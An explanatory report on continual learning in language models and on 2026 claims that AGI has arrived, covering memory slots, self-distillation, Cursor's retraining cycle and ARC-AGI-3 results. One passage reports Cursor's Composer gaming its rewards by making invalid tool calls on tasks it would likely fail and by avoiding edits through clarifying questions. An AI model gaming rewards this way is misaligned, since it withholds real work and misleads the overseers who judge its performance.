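Skills that are hard to put into words are the more serious obstacle. A video editor may know that a pause is half a second too long without being able to say why. Patel's example of pupils learning the saxophone from written notes relies on this difficulty, but those pupils had never played. An experienced saxophonist who joins a new band can follow a note like "play behind the beat" because it refers to something the player can already do. Similarly, the more skills a model acquires before release, the more a short note or a few saved examples can convey. Notes could therefore be enough for an assistant adapting familiar skills to a particular office, but they are much less likely to be enough for a skill unlike anything in the model's training, which may require changing the weights.

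## 2025 and 2026: letting models learn after release by changing their weights

Developers can change a released model's weights at any time by fine-tuning it, which works like the original training but uses much less data. The shop manager's company could fine-tune the assistant every night on the day's conversations, so that it starts Tuesday with the rule about returns in its weights and doesn't need to look for a note. This plan fails for several reasons, and each method that researchers proposed in 2025 and 2026 addresses only some of them.

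### Why training on each day's work fails

The oldest problem is forgetting. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning to teach a small language model 1,000 trivia facts one after another, and its score on a separate set of general questions fell by 89%.

Choosing what to train on is also hard. A model trained on Monday's transcript learns to reproduce all of it, including both the wrong sales total and the correction. Patel argued in June 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, that people get better at a job by keeping a few lessons rather than memorising everything that happened. Reinforcement learning could pick out what matters, but it needs a reward, and a manager's silence about Tuesday's report is an unclear one, since the manager may be satisfied or may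 not have read it.

One user also supplies very few examples. In *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era*, O'Neill and Partridge (2026) compare a model that summarises documents with one that works as an employee. The summariser sees thousands of documents, so its developer can keep collecting data and retraining it. O'Neill and Partridge consider continual learning for such narrow tasks "essentially solved". But a model working as an employee may get an instruction once and have to follow it from then on, in a job whose tasks nobody can list in advance.

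Finally, separate weights for each customer are expensive. A server normally loads one set of weights and uses it to answer many customers at once, and *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that individual weights would prevent this. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so a thousand personal copies would need 140 terabytes.

A common way to cut this cost is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. Suppose one part of a model is a 4,096 by 4,096 grid, or 16.8 million weights. LoRA might train two thin grids, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, and add their product to the original. Together, the thin grids contain about 131,000 weights, less than 1% as many. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares this to putting a sticky note in a cookbook, which is fine for a small change but won't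 turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual. LoRA doesn't prevent forgetting either. In the trivia experiment, the model's score on the general questions still fell by 71%.

A model that learns from its users can also learn from malicious ones. The computer scientist Yejin Choi warned at Davos in January 2026 that if a model keeps changing after release, the safety tests its developer ran beforehand may no longer be valid.

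### Changing only a few memory slots

Lin and colleagues reduced forgetting by changing a much smaller part of the model. They replaced the usual block of weights in one of its 22 layers with a table of a million memory slots. Each slot has a key, which determines when the model uses it, and a list of 1,024 numbers that feed into the output. For each token, the model runs four separate searches and uses the 32 best-matching slots from each.

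Some slots help with nearly everything, such as grammar, so changing them would damage unrelated abilities. To find slots that are specific to the new material, Lin and colleagues borrowed a formula that search engines use to find a document's distinctive words:

*score = (uses of the slot in this batch ÷ all slot uses in this batch) × log((1,000 + 1) ÷ (background batches that use the slot + 1))*

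The 1,000 background batches are samples of ordinary training text. A slot used in all of them scores zero, however often it is used for the new fact, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. A slot that accounts for 0.1% of the uses for the new fact but appears in only nine background batches scores about 0.005. Training then changes the 500 highest-scoring slots and nothing else in the model.

With this method the model learned the trivia as well as with ordinary fine-tuning, and its score on the general questions fell by only 11%. Learning a single fact required changing very few slots. Changing 25 was enough for the model to learn that the cat in the television comedy *Rising Damp* was called Vienna. In a second experiment, the model read 1,824 passages from Wikipedia one at a time. With ordinary fine-tuning or LoRA, it could answer questions about the passages as well as with the new method,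 but it forgot much more.

The main experiments used a model with 1.3 billion weights, tiny by current standards, and the researchers had built the memory table into it from the start. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added such tables to existing models and again found little forgetting. By contrast, models that were fully fine-tuned learned little and became much worse at mathematical reasoning.

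Both papers tested how well models learn facts, which notes already handle fairly well. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this and say their larger aim is for agents to improve at work such as programming, where it is hard to look up the right memory. O'Neill and Partridge doubt that the method will extend that far. A skill draws on many of the same features as other skills, and that sharing lets a model cope with unfamiliar cases. The early remedies for forgetting ran into the same problem, because giving different patterns separate units reduced the sharing.

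Jessy Lin has since co-founded a company, Engram, to pursue the idea. According to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Engram aims to put a team's knowledge into a model's weights so that the model knows the team's company as well as someone who has worked there for several years.

### Parts that learn at different speeds

Google's Nested Learning changes more of the model but spreads the changes over different timescales. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, describe an ordinary language model as having two extreme speeds. Its attention mechanism, which relates each token to the earlier ones, adapts at every token but keeps nothing after the session. Its feedforward blocks, which store much of what the model learned in training, never change after release. The new design, called Hope, uses a chain of feedforward blocks that update at different intervals.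 Each block follows this rule:

*every C tokens: new weights = old weights − η × (sum of the gradients over the last C tokens)*

The gradient shows how the prediction error would change if each weight moved a little, η sets the size of the step, and *C* is the block's interval, the number of tokens between updates to its weights. A block with an interval of 512 tokens updates four times as often as one with an interval of 2,048. If new text makes the fast block lose some knowledge, the slow one may still have it. Training also links the fast blocks' starting weights to the slow blocks, so some of the lost knowledge can return.

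Behrouz and colleagues added new blocks to existing Llama 3 models, the largest with 8 billion weights, and trained the converted models on another 15 billion tokens. For comparison, they gave the same extra training to copies without the blocks. In one set of tests, the models had to sort text into categories that arrived in stages, such as 77 kinds of question from bank customers. The converted models did best on all three datasets, ahead of the unconverted models and elastic weight consolidation.

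In another test, the models learned to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, from material in the context window. An ordinary model could learn either language alone but lost most of what it had learned when given one after the other. A version with three extra levels of memory translated both languages nearly as well as the ordinary model did when it learned each one separately.

Other gains were small. The researchers also trained models from scratch and tested whether they could find facts hidden in 16,000 tokens of text. Models that combined attention with the new blocks beat ordinary models on five of six tasks, but by more than four points on only one. The full version of Hope replaces attention with memories that generate their own learning targets and set how strongly they update, a limited form of self-modification. It scored 14.8% on one of the tasks, compared with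 61.4% for an ordinary model.

The largest full version of Hope had 1.3 billion weights and trained on 100 billion tokens. The roboticist Chris Paxton told Transformer that it was far from useful for anything beyond "toy tasks". Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, said it probably just made models "forget a little bit less", and that people still had to prepare the training data. Ali Behrouz, the lead author, told an investor who asked that he doubted the work was enough to solve continual learning.

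Almost all of Hope's weights can change for each user, so it would also be among the most expensive of these designs to serve.

### Training on the text being read

Test-time training treats whatever the model is reading as training data. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), the model attends only to a window of recent text. As it reads, it keeps predicting the next token and updating its weights, so the weights hold a compressed version of text that has left the window. The initial training searches for starting weights that will predict well after these updates. SEAL's outer loop also prepared the model for later weight updates, but did so by teaching it to write better training notes.

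Test-time training takes the same time per token at any length, while full attention slows down as the text grows because it compares each new token with all the earlier ones. At 128,000 tokens, the longest text in the main comparison, test-time training was 2.7 times faster. It also kept its advantage in prediction as the text got longer. However, the model is worse at finding one exact detail in a long text, a disadvantage that O'Neill and Partridge think is acceptable.

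An earlier Google system, Titans, adds a small memory network to the main model and updates that network most strongly when the text is surprising. It measures surprise by the size of the gradient and carries some of it forward, so that the text after a surprising event also updates the memory. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, the largest version had 760 million weights, and a fine-tuned version correctly answered more than 90% of questions about texts a million tokens long.

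These results make test-time training a promising replacement for very long context windows. But they measure how well a model handles one long text, and an assistant that read a year of sales reports this way might not get better at writing them.

### Learning from the model's own better-informed answers

A model often does a task better when its context window includes an example. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use this to make the model its own teacher. One copy, the teacher, is given the request and an expert's demonstration. The other, the student, is given only the request and writes an answer. Training then moves the student's probabilities for each token towards the teacher's.

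In methods of this kind, the usual measure of the gap between them at each token is:

*gap = sum over possible next tokens of p × log(p ÷ q)*

Here *p* is the student's probability for a token and *q* is the teacher's. Suppose the shop's assistant is about to write either "gross" or "net" before the word "sales". The student, without Monday's correction, gives "gross" 80% and "net" 20%. The teacher, with the correction, gives them 10% and 90%. The gap is 0.8 × log 8 + 0.2 × log(0.2 ÷ 0.9), or about 1.4. In the rest of the report, where the correction makes no difference, the two give the same probabilities and the gap is zero. The training therefore concentrates on the correction and mostly leaves other abilities alone.

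This solves two of the problems with nightly training. The student gets feedback on every token instead of one score for the whole report, and nobody has to write a scoring program. Shenfeld and colleagues found that models trained this way learned new skills and knowledge better than with ordinary fine-tuning on the same demonstrations, and forgot much less. One model learned several skills in sequence without getting worse at the earlier ones.

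However, if the model misreads the correction in its context window while acting as teacher, it will train the misreading into its weights. For cases where no demonstration is available, *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes a variant that gives the teacher feedback such as error messages instead. Also, once the student makes a mistake, the rest of its answer follows from it, so the teacher's advice on the rest is of little use. Patel suggests having the teacher rewrite the answer from the mistake onward.

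### What happens after hundreds of updates

Learning a few skills in sequence is a much easier test than years of work. In September 2026, three researchers discussed the harder case with Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. They were John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI; Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra; and Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at Baseten, which trains and runs models for other companies.

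张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?", or recursive self-improvement) summarises a trade-off that O'Neill described. When a company makes many small updates to a model for one customer or task, supervised fine-tuning or distillation on the model's own answers leads to catastrophic forgetting after a few hundred updates. Reinforcement learning changes the weights much less, so it preserves general abilities better but adds little new knowledge.

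O'Neill and Partridge had explained in February why the two kinds of training differ. The penalty in supervised training is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives the right answer. It grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, so a very unfamiliar answer forces a large change. Reinforcement learning works only with answers the model already produces, so its changes tend to be smaller. They cited an experiment in which a model learned seven tasks in a row. Supervised training caused significant forgetting, while reinforcement learning preserved performance on the earlier tasks almost completely.

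The drawback of reinforcement learning is that it can be slow to teach new facts, such as the name of the cat called Vienna. If a model gives "Vienna" a probability of one in 10,000, it will need about 10,000 guesses on average to produce a correct answer that can be rewarded. Supervised training supplies the name in the first example. Reinforcement learning therefore suits an assistant that can already subtract returns but sometimes fails to, and is a poor way to teach it the names of the shop's suppliers.

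O'Neill's remark about distillation seems to contradict Shenfeld and colleagues, whose model learned several skills without getting worse. Both can be right if the damage from each update is too small to notice until hundreds have accumulated. O'Neill was speaking from experience and gave no measurements in the summary, so it is uncertain when forgetting sets in.

Millidge added that a model that keeps training from the same starting point eventually stops improving, so companies still have to train new base models. Similarly, the networks trained on thousands of image tasks lost their plasticity. The three researchers expected the interval between new versions to shrink from about three months to a week, then a day and finally an hour, at which point they thought continual learning would be truly solved.

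Sutton is more confident, and in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The published version did not stop forgetting, so his claim goes beyond the 2024 results. He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn from their own experience.

O'Neill and Partridge conclude instead that continual learning gets harder as a model covers more subjects. They build on Millidge's argument about parts of a network that have to communicate. Suppose one part sends a signal for danger and another has learned to respond to it. If further training changes the signal, the second part no longer responds to it. A model that handles only insurance claims has fewer such connections to break than one that also handles law, medicine and Mandarin. They therefore expect thousands of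 specialised models that learn continually, with another model directing each request to the right one.

Baseten sells the infrastructure for running many specialised models, so its staff have a commercial interest in this forecast. Even so, a group of specialised models could be a workaround, meeting a definition of AGI based on useful work, provided most tasks fall clearly within one model's specialty. An office manager's day would be harder to divide up, since it might include a contract, a broken printer and an upset customer.

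### A coding model that retrains every five hours

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, already retrains models on what its users do. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit and learns from which suggestions people accept. Latent Space reports that the company updates the model every two hours. Patel says it handles more than 400 million requests a day.

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a similar cycle for Composer, Cursor's model for longer programming tasks:

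1. The company collects billions of tokens from people's sessions with the current version.
2. Software turns their reactions into rewards, for example by checking whether they kept an edit.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts all the weights.
4. The new version goes through a set of tests, and Cursor releases it if it has not become significantly worse.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison on real users, the retrained Composer 1.5 made edits that were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, but they don't need to be large if a company can repeat the cycle several times a day.

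Composer also learned to exploit the rewards. Cursor at first threw out examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail in order to avoid a penalty. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, since it could not lose points for code it hadn't written. Engineers noticed that it was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

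Cursor's cycle is continual learning for the product as a whole, because the model improves after release and the tests guard against losing old skills. But the cycle doesn't teach the model one person's job. All users share the same weights, and Jackson and colleagues say the feedback is so noisy that each update needs a large batch. An assistant that handles 10,000 tokens a day would take about 400 years of working days to reach even one billion tokens. Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations, which have more data than one person but far less than all Cursor users combined.

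Greenblatt had expected developers to pool feedback in this way. It works well for programmers, who use the same languages and tools and often react within an hour.

### Patel's case for returning experience to the weights

Patel's June 2026 essay begins with the bet he thought the leading labs were making. Training models on millions of automatically scored tasks may make them so good at learning within a session that their weights never need to change after release. People often need six months to become useful in a new job, but a long enough context window could hold six months of experience.

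He doubted that this would work, partly because of slow progress in teaching models to operate a computer. Software can easily check whether an agent ordered the right item from an online shop, but reinforcement learning needs thousands of attempts from the same starting point, and a real shop would block a thousand agents trying the same purchase. Developers can build copies of websites for practice, but not of an election, a court case or a new company, where the result may take years and the events can't be rerun. To learn from these, an AI has to learn a lot from a small amount of real experience.

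Models can do that within a session, but keeping the session takes a lot of memory. At 10,000 tokens a day, six months of work comes to about 1.25 million tokens. Llama 3 needs 320 kilobytes per token, so storing them takes 400 gigabytes for one user, nearly three times as much as the 70-billion-weight model itself. Newer designs compress the context, but Patel thought compressing it into the weights was valuable in its own right, because that keeps general lessons and drops the details. He also pointed out that labs use 30–50% of their computing power to serve users, without using it to improve their models.

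Patel favoured self-distillation for moving lessons into the weights. He also suggested a more speculative method he called dreaming, in which the model builds a simulation of its work and practises in it. This would change the weights, whereas he guessed that a planned Claude Code feature of the same name would have the model write notes for itself. A system called EfficientZero gives the idea some support, though an office is much harder to simulate than the Atari games it plays. After two hours on an unfamiliar game, it would probably beat a person who had played for the same time, because it plays dozens of simulated games for every step in the real one.

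Patel pictured an AI at the end of 2027 that works alongside someone for a week and then gets a thumbs up or down. If the week went well, the shared base model absorbs what the AI learned, and every user benefits. But one thumbs up gives little information about which of the week's decisions were good. Forgetting is a bigger concern, because a shared model that absorbed each customer's week separately could pass 300 updates on its first day, while a model updated once a week for one customer would take about six years to reach that number. Combining thousands of weeks into one update would help, as it does for Cursor, but would favour lessons common to many customers.

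### The predictions for 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more optimistic than most of these researchers. According to Transformer, he said in August 2025 that the company had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas later predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. In May 2025, Douglas had expected only that models would begin learning on the job within about two years.

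With less than four weeks of 2026 left, Douglas's prediction looks wrong on the public evidence. He didn't define "satisfying", but a reasonable test is whether a general assistant can learn one person's job over several months, through changes to its weights, without losing other abilities. Published methods have shown only parts of this, mostly on small models. In September Schulman, Millidge and O'Neill still discussed continual learning as an open problem, and in October results on a benchmark of office work showed that learning across tasks remained a key challenge. A lab could have an unreleased system that does better. Douglas would have a stronger case if he had meant to include good notes and shared retraining like Cursor's.

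Amodei's remark is harder to judge because he gave no date. In its favour, simple changes to training greatly reduced forgetting within about a year. Self-distillation needs no new kind of network, and memory slots can be added to existing models. But it is still unclear whether any of these methods would keep working through hundreds of updates to a leading model, which is the difficult part. Transformer reported that Karpathy thought the field was "three or four or five" big papers away from a solution.

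In the September discussion, Schulman expected AI to surpass top experts at all mental work on a computer in three to four years, and Millidge expected this in about five. O'Neill said five to ten years, partly because so many tasks require continual learning and the use of very long contexts, which he considered weaknesses of current systems.

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI forecasts online, argued around the end of 2025 that even a successful release of continual learning might not bring AGI much closer. He expected the first version to work like a very long context window that loses little quality, and to change perhaps a hundredth of the weights so that companies could still serve many customers at once. This would help a model adapt to an office and learn more about its job. But Nesov thought deep skill, such as models' ability in mathematics, came from reinforcement learning, which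 developers still had to apply to one chosen skill at a time. He therefore didn't think continual learning alone was a reason to move AGI forecasts up to 2026–2028, unless AIs could run reinforcement learning on themselves to add the skills they lacked.

One reader objected that continual learning should greatly increase the length of task an AI can complete. In one round of self-distillation, the student learns to do without help what the teacher could already do with the right material in its context window, which supports Nesov's view. But Patel expects the gains to build up, because the improved model starts the next week with more skill and can attempt work that was previously just too hard. A fair test would be whether a model that had learned this way for months could do tasks that the original could not do even with access to all the same records. Experiments with these methods have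 been too short to tell.

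## 2026: claims that AGI has arrived, and tests of unfamiliar tasks

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might come to see it as the first AGI. According to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Three days later the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, Jensen Huang, posted that "AGI has arrived".

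Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports. Huang also had a commercial interest. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with another 400,000 to come, according to Revell (2026) in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. Huang had already announced AGI's arrival once that year, citing the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

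Brockman's claim is more useful to forecasters, because he explained his view of memory. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Ben Thompson asked whether it was enough for a model to write things down, or whether AGI had to learn continuously. Brockman answered that the important thing was whether the system can learn from its users and adapt to them, and that whether memories sit in the weights or in a scratchpad is a detail. He thought notes had gone "unreasonably far" towards that kind of learning, even with fairly short context windows.

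On this view, a good enough workaround is as good as the ability itself, so the evidence for AGI should include a test of whether notes make Astra better at someone's job over several months, but Brockman cited no such test. One of his examples shows how notes can go wrong. OpenAI's staff had spent much of the year writing "skills", instructions that tell its models how the company does things, and a number of these now make Astra perform worse because it can find better methods on its own.

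The term "AGI" had become so loosely defined that almost any arrival date could fit. Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had already declared in 2023 that AGI had arrived, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who adopted the term before companies did, thinks today's models don't qualify. He expects a truly intelligent system to learn and reason better than people after reading far less than they do.

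### Astra and the published tests

The AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on AGI, compared Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) begins by noting that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition or a test, and that no test of AGI is generally accepted.

Astra's best results were in mathematics and unfamiliar games. It scored 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, and almost 100% on the games of ARC-AGI-3 in one of two setups. It scored lower on computer work, with 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary software, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Progress on OSWorld was still fast. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* estimates that the model needs about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, took about 75 minutes and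 scored 65.7%.

There was no direct evidence for other tests. The AGI Society could point only to results from earlier GPT models on Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, and on the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain. The list also includes the Wozniak Coffee Test, in which a machine has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, which a language model can't attempt without a robot.

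The missing evidence matters most for memory. Astra has no published score on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten-part test or on Continual Learning Bench, so neither test can support the claim that Astra is AGI.

Marcus prefers the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage. According to the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, he wrote around the time of Astra's release that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. Forrester objects that several of the ten look more like superintelligence than AGI, and that Marcus had already helped write a definition of AGI that is easier to meet.

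His remark may also be going out of date. One of the ten tasks is to turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Within days, OpenAI disclosed that Astra had formalised and verified a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The bet requires this ability for proofs in general, so one case doesn't settle it. The AGI Society also points out that a stronger internal model than Astra found the proof. Abilities spread across several systems don't show that any one of them is general.

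OpenAI's charter defines AGI differently, as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, said that OpenAI's definitions expose "serious flaws" in the claims about Astra, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*. Success at mathematics and games is weak evidence that a model can do most economically valuable work, but the games do test how quickly it can learn.

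### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games that the ARC Prize Foundation designed to be unlike anything a player has seen. Nobody tells the player the rules, what the controls do or how to win. In one game, the player must get through a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says the benchmark tests the ability to explore, work out how the game behaves, choose a goal and plan how to reach it.

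The foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The score therefore depends on how many actions the AI takes as well as on whether it finishes. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, who solved all the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. If the baseline is 40, an AI that takes 80 actions has needed twice as much experience to complete the level.

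When ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026, leading models scored under 1%. Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter that lets OpenAI's models keep their working state. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

| Model | Standard setup | With adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models, March 2026 | under 1% | – |
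| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 79% | – |

With the adapter and its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has figured out how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected that even an AI that solved the games would need far more exploration than people do.

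Astra's notes partly show how it did this. It invented a shorthand for each game; for example, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" recorded two moves of a plan. In a separate experiment, ARC Prize let it write and run code. For the maze game, it wrote separate programs for finding routes, for combat, for the patrols, and for checking its predictions against what happened on the screen. The people in the human tests had no such tools, so the result of this experiment measures the model and its software together.

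These games are close to the video-game task in Marcus's bet, though much simpler than commercial games. They also provide some evidence that models don't always need far more experience than people to learn something new. Bach could reply that, as with Claude's Pokémon run, the comparison leaves out the model's training. AI companies may also have built similar games after March for their models to practice on.

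### What the adapter kept

Both setups used the same Astra weights and the same games. In the standard setup, the model keeps nothing between turns except the notes it chooses to write. The adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts the conversation when it gets long.

Keeping this state improved Astra's score more than raising the reasoning setting did. In the standard setup, the score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the reasoning setting. With the adapter, it was at least 96.7%, even with reasoning switched off. A model that isn't reasoning has little hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of the benefit probably came from keeping the record of earlier moves. The adapter also saved money, because the model didn't have to work the same things out again. At the highest reasoning setting, a full run cost $17,332 with the adapter and $26,098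 without it.

For tasks of this length, a large part of the apparent gap came from the software around the model. A forecaster who saw only the standard score might have concluded that Astra couldn't learn a third of the games efficiently, and might have added years to a forecast for a missing ability that a change to that software could supply. The score with the adapter is also arguably the fairer comparison with people, since human players kept their memories between moves.

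ARC Prize still thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard setup. That score matters because an assistant that works in an office for months has to choose what to write down, and the standard setup tests a small version of that skill. Astra lost more than a third of its score when it had to rely on its own notes. The November models' higher scores in the standard setup suggest that this skill is improving, although better play could explain some of the rise.

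Neither score shows that a model can learn a job over months. In ARC Prize's tests, people attempted about nine games in 90 minutes, or one every ten minutes. Six months of full-time work is about 1,040 hours, more than 6,000 times as long as one game. The games also have fixed rules and definite endings, whereas an office's customers, software and priorities keep changing. The adapter preserves what happened in a game but doesn't make Astra better at the next one.

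ARC Prize had said from the start that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it doesn't call Astra AGI. It considers the result a major milestone and is looking for ways to test open-ended invention and recursive self-improvement.

### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google researchers published in November, tests almost exactly this. It asked 18 models questions such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

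The researchers began with mistakes that people had shared on social media, then wrote new questions of the same kinds. They kept a question only if it was easy to explain, needed no expertise, and at least one of five leading models from spring 2026 got it wrong. For each question they wrote variants that changed details such as names or the layout of a picture. Four people then answered each original question without tools. The researchers removed unclear questions and those that fewer than three of the four people got right, which left 136 families of four questions, or 544 in all.

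Each model answered every question six times, with no tools. The headline measure is the chance that it gets all four questions in a family right four times each, which makes 16 correct answers in a row. For one question, the calculation is:

*chance of four correct answers = ways to choose 4 of the correct answers ÷ ways to choose 4 of all 6 answers*

If a model answers correctly five times out of six, the chance that four of those answers, picked at random, are all correct is 33%, because only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four leave out the wrong answer. A family's score is the product of the results for its four questions.

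| Model | Right on a single try | All 16 right | All 16 right, mathematics and rule-following | All 16 right, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 75.2% | 51.5% |

Walsh's prediction seems likely to hold, but the models are better at these questions than the right-hand columns suggest. Individual people answered the original questions correctly 90.8% of the time, a lower rate than any model in the table achieved on the full set. The selection also favoured people, because the researchers kept questions that models got wrong and most people got right. They never asked anyone to answer a question 16 times, so there is no human figure to compare with the stricter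 score.

GPT-6.2 Astra's errors must be concentrated in a few questions. It gave 16 correct answers in a row 92.4% of the time. If its errors were spread evenly and independently, its 97.8% success rate would produce such a run only about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70). Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

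The difficult questions often depended on a detail in the picture. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, though they rarely failed the other three. About 73% of all wrong answers were errors of visual perception, mainly misjudged positions or miscounted objects. Another 8% came from answering the familiar version of a riddle or accepting a false premise.

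None of these failures comes from missing memory between sessions, because each question is self-contained. They persist partly because the models can't learn. A model that miscounts the mugs today will probably miscount them tomorrow, even if someone corrects it. But a note reminding it to look more carefully might not help much. Reducing Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning from high to low cut its score on mathematics and rule-following by 42.4 points but its vision score by only 3.1, which suggests that the model has trouble seeing the picture and that longer reasoning adds little.

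Developers can improve a model's vision by training a new version. Claude Fable 5.1 got all 16 answers right in 49.7% of families, and Fable 5.2 did so in 73.7%. This unreliability is an obstacle to automating work that depends on reading charts or screens, but fixing it doesn't seem to require continual learning.

### A trial on Epoch AI's own work

Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, calls the new Claude model "almost" AGI in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). He defines AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. This definition leaves out most jobs, because using a computer is only one part of them. He thinks the model's remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors, which makes them harder to describe.

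In *How close is AI to taking my job*, Epoch AI proposed choosing tasks that people do at work and regularly checking how well AI does them. Anson Ho, a researcher there, tried this with his own job. The AI failed every task, though Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026).

In the larger trial, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather background information and use tools, and staff graded the results by hand against the standard they apply to one another's work. In October the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

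Hong reports that in the November results, GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 65%, but Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82%. The two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, so the benchmarks did not reflect a large difference in how well the models do this kind of work. If the October and November rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best model gained 17 points from one version to the next. An ordinary new release can evidently close part of the gap without the model learning anything on the job.

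Although the average was 82%, no model met Epoch's standard on any task, so someone would have had to find and fix the problems in every piece of work. The trial is small and covers a single research organisation, whose work may be harder to automate than routine office work.

Some of the shortfall could come from missing experience. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor at analysing a data centre, but not the level it expects of an employee. The models may have lacked the knowledge people build up by working somewhere, much as outside contractors took far longer than the maintainers to fix METR's software. Or Epoch may expect a higher standard from its employees. Repeating the trial after giving the models the files and feedback from a year of similar projects would help to separate the two explanations.

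Most of the weaknesses Hong describes in the research tasks look more like poor judgement than a lack of memory. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. A new employee with no memory of past projects could still try a second approach or notice which result mattered. Experience might improve a model's judgement over time, as it does in people, but only if the model could recognise good work.

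The models were poor at this too, and preferred their own output to better work by people. If they learned from experience without someone checking the results, they could easily pick up the wrong lessons.

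## November 2026: faster AI research shortens the forecasts

Models that can't recognise good work may still speed up research if people or automatic tests judge it for them. On 5 November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* gave an outside estimate of how much research at one leading lab had sped up. Within three weeks, several well-known forecasters had moved their forecast dates earlier by a year or more.

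### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

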